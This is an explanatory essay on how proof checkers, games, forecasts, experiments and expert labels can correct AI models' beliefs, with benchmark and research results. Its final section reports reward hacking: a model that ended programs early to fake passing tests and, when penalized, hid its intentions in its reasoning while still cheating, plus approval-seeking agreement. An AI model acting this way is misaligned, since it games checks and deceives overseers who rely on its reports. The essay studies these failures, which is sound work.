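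### Proofs that contradicted the experts

The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list of n numbers add up to zero. A textbook method takes about n² steps, and computer scientists widely believed that no method could lower the exponent below 2. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) presents a method that takes about n^1.9992 steps. It also refutes a similar belief about finding the shortest route between every two points in a network, lowering the exponent from 3 to 2.9995. Claude discovered the algorithm, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened it. Claude then verified the main results in Lean, a proof checker that accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules.

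The gain in speed is tiny. For a billion numbers, n^1.9992 is only 1.6% smaller than n², before counting any extra overhead in the new method. But the experts' belief was false, and researchers had linked these problems to dozens of others, so one algorithm showed that a whole family of problems was easier than they had thought.

Bill Gasarch, a computer scientist who held the old belief, had written down his reasons two years earlier, and he published them in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). He thought it worth noting that many people had looked for a faster method and failed, but he didn't count this as mathematical evidence. He wanted a theorem showing that a faster method for 3SUM would have sweeping consequences, like the one that supports the belief that P ≠ NP, but without one he had only his opinion. In October, AI proofs refuted three of four such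 assumptions that he favoured and confirmed the other.

Many failed attempts may not be many independent tests, because researchers who read the same papers tend to try the same methods. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried approaches like Claude's, using other algebraic identities. The identity that worked, and the algorithm built on it, had been in print for more than forty years. Researchers also knew part of the route from there to 3SUM, since they knew that a fast method for a certain problem about triangles in networks would speed up 3SUM and shortest paths too. They had taken this as a sign that the triangle problem was hard, although most of what was needed to refute that conclusion was already in the literature.

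Expectations about matrix multiplication were wrong too. A matrix is a grid of numbers, and the number of steps needed to multiply two n-by-n matrices grows as a power of n. In 2021, Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* reported that opinions on whether this power could be 2 depended on a sense of how the world should be. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, says that many researchers expected it to be 2, and that by 2024 the best known method had a power of about 2.371. On 2 October 2026, OpenAI released a proof that 9/4 (2.25) is achievable, and several mathematicians soon re-proved or extended the result. On 24 November, OpenAI proved that no method can do better. Doubling the size of two large matrices therefore multiplies the work by about 4.76, rather than the 4 many had hoped for.

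A check can change people's minds before they understand the argument. The exponential time hypothesis says, roughly, that the time needed to solve a standard logic puzzle called 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the number of variables. OpenAI refuted it in October, and Anthropic published its own refutation soon afterwards. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) is labelled as having only "some parts" that humans understand, although the proof checker Lean has checked the result. Lance Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that he hadn't verified OpenAI's proof himself but that it was safe to assume the hypothesis was false. By then, two other researchers had posted simpler proofs. Most experts learned of the refutation second-hand, but any of them could run the checker.

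People can also replace a refuted belief with a similar one. Gasarch suggests that researchers could now conjecture that 3SUM needs about n^1.5 steps, though an AI system could disprove that too.

### How a proof lets a model contradict its training text

Before October 2026, a model that only predicted text would probably have said that 3SUM has no faster method, because that is what computer scientists wrote. Asking it a thousand times and taking the most common answer would have made the mistake more certain. A proof checker removes the need for the model to consider the unpopular answer likely. The model has to produce a valid proof only once in many attempts, and the checker picks it out. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in N independent attempts is

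1 − (1 − p)^N

With p at 1 in 10,000, a model that makes 30,000 attempts has a 95% chance of finding a proof.

The checker has to be extremely reliable for this to work. Suppose it accepts every valid proof but also a fraction f of the invalid ones. The share of accepted proofs that are valid is then

p / [p + f × (1 − p)]

| Invalid proofs that the checker accepts | Accepted proofs that are valid, if 1 attempt in 10,000 is valid |
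|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 100 | 1% |

If a referee accepts one in a hundred invalid proofs and half of the proofs submitted are valid, about 99% of the accepted proofs are correct. The same referee is almost useless in a search where nearly every attempt fails, because most of the accepted proofs could then be invalid.

Human refereeing also takes a lot of expert time. First Proof Project's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) gave five AI systems ten research problems whose human proofs were at most 12 pages long, and grading the answers took about 30 experts a week. OpenAI's proof about matrix multiplication is much longer, at 111 pages. Mistakes do get into proofs that no program has checked. Maier reports that in October OpenAI withdrew three unformalized manuscripts in algebraic geometry after a sign error was found.

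Developers can also train the model on whatever the checker accepts, which makes the model more likely to produce valid but unpopular steps. Yang and colleagues warn that people's feedback may stop being informative once a model is as capable as its raters, but a proof checker does not have this limitation.

### Go players after AlphaGo

In the board game Go, correction passed from people to a model and back to people. AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, first learned to predict the moves of strong human players. It then improved by playing against itself, using the result of each game as the check. In 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. AlphaGo estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would have played its most famous move in that match.

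Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, used a Go program to estimate the quality of more than 5.8 million moves made by professional players from 1950 to 2021. Players made significantly better moves after superhuman programs appeared. They also made more moves that nobody had tried before, and these new moves became associated with better play.

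Because a program judged the moves, players who copied such programs would also have scored well. This matters less in Go than in most subjects, because the programs' moves were already known to win games. If people copied a model's answers about knuckles, their beliefs would also move closer to the model's, but they would have no game to test whether the model was right.

### Slow and noisy checks

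Forecasts can eventually be checked, but a single outcome is weak evidence of who forecast well. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and one forecaster says 70% while another says 60%. Under squared-error scoring, the second forecaster will still do better whenever the event doesn't happen, which is 30% of the time. The first forecaster's score is better by only 0.01 on average, and the difference has a standard deviation of about 0.09 across questions. The better forecaster's lead is likely to stand out clearly from chance only after roughly 340 independent questions of this kind.

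Since 2024, the forecasting website Metaculus has compared a team of its professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots. The table shows the bots' scores as reported by Wilson (2026) in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. A score of zero would mean the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

| Season | Bots' score against professionals | Clear win for the professionals? |
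|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The gap was widest in April–June 2025 and had nearly closed by spring 2026. In summer 2026, two equally good teams would have shown a gap at least as large as the observed one about 94% of the time, so we can't tell from that result which team is better, and either could have a modest advantage. When Wilson ranked forecasters individually, professionals took the top four places and six of the top ten, compared with nine of the top ten the season before.

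A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, far worse than the top ten. Pooling more opinions helped less than using resolved questions to identify which bots to trust.

Forecasting results can correct people's beliefs about AI as well. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who has worked with an AI forecasting company, wrote in 2025 that the best language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), he says this was probably true then but the bots are now close. He changed his mind within a year because enough questions had resolved. A forecast of how many of today's teenagers will have arthritis at 70 could not correct anyone that quickly, and developers would replace the model that made it many times before the answer was known.

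### What an experiment settles

Experiments let a model choose which of its beliefs to test, instead of waiting for events. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) measured how well models do this on eight open-ended AI research problems. Each model designed an experiment, read the result and decided what to try next. For every model, the same separate coding agent ran the experiments, so that programming skill wouldn't affect the comparison. Each run ended after 40 hours of computing on an H100, a powerful AI chip, or after 120 hours of elapsed time.

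Sherburn compared the models with the best attempt on each problem from a group of 24 human experts. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient, so it could reach an expert's score with about 43% of the computing used for experiments. The uncertainty range runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so its advantage could be slight or very large. A model that learns this well from experiments has a way to correct beliefs it took from text, at least on problems where a computer can run the experiment and score the result.

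The scores show which approaches worked better on these eight problems, but people still have to decide what the scores mean. The best models have doubled their efficiency about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that, if efficiency is measured by the computing needed to match an expert. When measured by the final scores the models reach, the doubling time has been about 14.6 months over the whole period, with no sign of a speed-up. Repeating the experiment would not settle which measure is the better guide to whether AI research is accelerating.

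The X-ray study of knuckles has the same limits. It showed that participants who cracked their knuckles had no more arthritis in their hands than those who didn't, but it didn't establish how accurately people in their seventies remember a habit from their twenties, or whether the result holds for people who crack their knuckles far more often. Researchers could test these points too, though each new study would also need interpreting. A model that learns from published science therefore learns both results, which provide ground truth, and explanations of those results, which may contain a shared mistake.

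### When expert opinion is the only answer key

Choosing which experiment to run is harder to check than running it. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can tell which of two proposals for AI safety research is better. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Experienced researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The final test contains 92 pairs, selected partly because the raters were highly confident about them. Baig and colleagues estimate that human researchers agree with the test's labels for which proposal is better 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time.

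The test is too small to separate models with similar scores. With 92 pairs, a model that guessed would usually score between 40% and 60%, so Fable 5's result is barely distinguishable from guessing.

A higher score would also be hard to interpret, because the labels record what experts preferred and not which project would have taught us more. Let c be the chance that a model picks the truly better proposal and l the chance that the label does. If their errors are independent, the model agrees with the label with probability

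c × l + (1 − c) × (1 − l)

Suppose experts' labels are right 80% of the time, and judges are scored by how often they agree with those labels. A perfect judge scores 80%. A judge that is also right 80% of the time but makes mistakes independently of the experts scores 68%. A judge that has learned to copy the experts, including their mistakes, scores 100%, although it is right only 80% of the time. Agreement with experts therefore has the same weakness as agreement between models. A test in September 2026 that compared models' answers on 3SUM with expert opinion would have marked down the correct answer.

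A funder could run both projects in each pair and see which did better. That would take months, luck would affect the outcome, and people would still have to judge which finding was more important.

### Substitutes for a decisive test

Without a decisive test, people can still look for contradictions. If a model gives a 30% chance that a law will pass and an 80% chance that it won't, people can tell before the vote that at least one of the figures is wrong. The same check works in ethics. Someone who thinks that lying is always wrong, but approves of lying to a murderer about where his victim is hiding, has to revise one of those beliefs. However, the contradiction doesn't show which one to revise, and a consistent set of beliefs can still be false, such as the beliefs that cracking your knuckles damages cartilage, that damaged cartilage causes arthritis, and that cracking your knuckles therefore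 causes arthritis.

In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) studied whether a model's explanations help readers spot its wrong answers. On mathematics problems, errors were easier to spot when the explanation was rewritten to show any conflicts between the solution and the model's other attempts. For factual questions, they used outside fact-checking to supply what the model couldn't. Changing the style of an explanation, or adding words that expressed the right amount of confidence, did not reliably help.

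A debate can give a judge more than one model's explanation would, because a second model can win by pointing out what the first left out. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, had two models argue for different answers to questions about a text that the judges couldn't see. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate. This is a large improvement, but the debaters could quote the text and the judges could see which quotations were genuine. No text settles whether a war was just, so the judge of a debate on that question may end up choosing the more persuasive model.

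Many disputes contain parts that someone can check. A city deciding whether to lower its speed limit can measure how many deaths the change would prevent and how much longer journeys would take, but not how much delay is worth accepting to save a life. Checking the facts still helps, because people who disagree about policy often disagree about them too. But small doubts add up, so a conclusion that needs five claims to be true is only 59% likely to hold if each claim is independently 90% likely to be true. Checking claims one by one can also miss an argument that misleads by leaving things out, as Costello and colleagues found when a model argued for conspiracy theories with true facts.

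Forecasts can test some of these parts. Before the city decides, supporters and opponents could each predict the number of road deaths with and without the lower limit. Only one of each side's two predictions can be checked, because the city can't both lower the limit and leave it alone. Comparing the city with similar ones helps, though cities that choose to lower their limits may already have been getting safer. Historians can make a similar test by predicting what an unopened archive will contain. If a historian argues that a king went to war because he had run out of money, the royal accounts should show that he had run out. Finding that he still had plenty would count against the theory, but finding that he had none would also fit other explanations of the war.

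### Does skill carry over to other subjects?

Training models on mathematics and programming, where answers can be checked, could improve their answers about history and policy if it makes them better at reasoning in general. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) found mixed evidence for this in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* They tested more than 20 openly available models that had extra training in reasoning, and most of those that did well in mathematics did not carry their gains over to other kinds of task. But the researchers also trained one model on mathematics alone in different ways. Rewarding correct answers improved its performance in other subjects as well, while having it imitate worked solutions often made it forget other abilities. These models are much weaker than today's, and most of the other tasks also had definite answers.

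AI forecasting offers some support for the more hopeful result. De Neufville doubted that language models could produce insights near the limits of human knowledge until they began to solve open problems in mathematics. Their forecasting improved over the same period. This doesn't prove that one skill produced the other, because developers also gave models more computing power, better tools and more recent information.

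In political science, models seem to have improved at some parts of research and not others. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) compared models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to choose better questions. Readers can often point to a specific fault in a flawed design, such as a missing comparison group, but it is harder to say what is wrong with a dull question. The models' weak results on research proposals fit this pattern, although in both cases a model could disagree with people for good reasons.

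A model's accuracy in checkable subjects may not make its mistakes there easier for people to notice. Zhu and colleagues compared seven models and found that the most accurate tended to give explanations that were among the least useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. Training one small model on human preferences seemed to make its explanations less useful. Before the training, its explanations on school arithmetic let automated raters catch 72% of the wrong answers they had at first accepted. After the training, the raters caught 60%.

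People may then trust a model too widely. Someone who hears that a model has solved a famous math problem has good reason to trust its proofs, but may also start to trust its views on criminal justice, where it has not been tested in a comparable way.

### When passing the check becomes the aim

A model trained against a check learns to do whatever passes it. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that OpenAI was training on programming tasks. The model learned to end a program before all the tests had run, with a signal that the system counted as success. When the researchers penalized it for planning such tricks in its written reasoning, it learned to hide its intentions and continued to cheat.

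Tricks can come to dominate training even when they are a small minority of attempts at first. Suppose 1% of a model's attempts fix a bug properly, 2% pass the tests without fixing it, and the rest fail. Two-thirds of the successes the model learns from are then tricks.

Tests of judgement can be even easier to fool. In *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste*, Wu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) examined the first version of their own test, which asked a model to choose the better of two pieces of creative work. The experts' preferred piece came first in 95.6% of the 250 pairs, so a program that always chose the first piece would have scored 95.6%. One that looked only for certain words in the file names would have scored 91.2%. Wu and colleagues could correct both faults once they had found them, but a model in training might have learned to exploit them first, and its rising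 score would have looked like improving taste.

Proof checkers resist this well, but a model could still prove a slightly different statement from the one people care about. For the matrix result, OpenAI used Comparator, a tool that confirms that a proof establishes exactly a given statement and uses only Lean's three standard axioms. A person then only has to read the statement, which Maier found short and clear, to see what the proof covers. It covers methods that add, subtract and multiply, while the paper's theorem also allows division. However, a 1973 result shows that division doesn't change the exponent over infinite number systems.

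In subjects without a decisive test, the usual check is people's approval, which a model can get by agreeing with them. Developers can keep some questions out of training and use them to see whether a higher score reflects real improvement, but they need a source other than approval for the answers. If a developer rewarded a model for saying that knuckle cracking is harmless, it would learn to say so. The developer could test whether it had learned to weigh evidence by asking about another popular health belief that good studies have tested and that the rewarded questions didn't cover.
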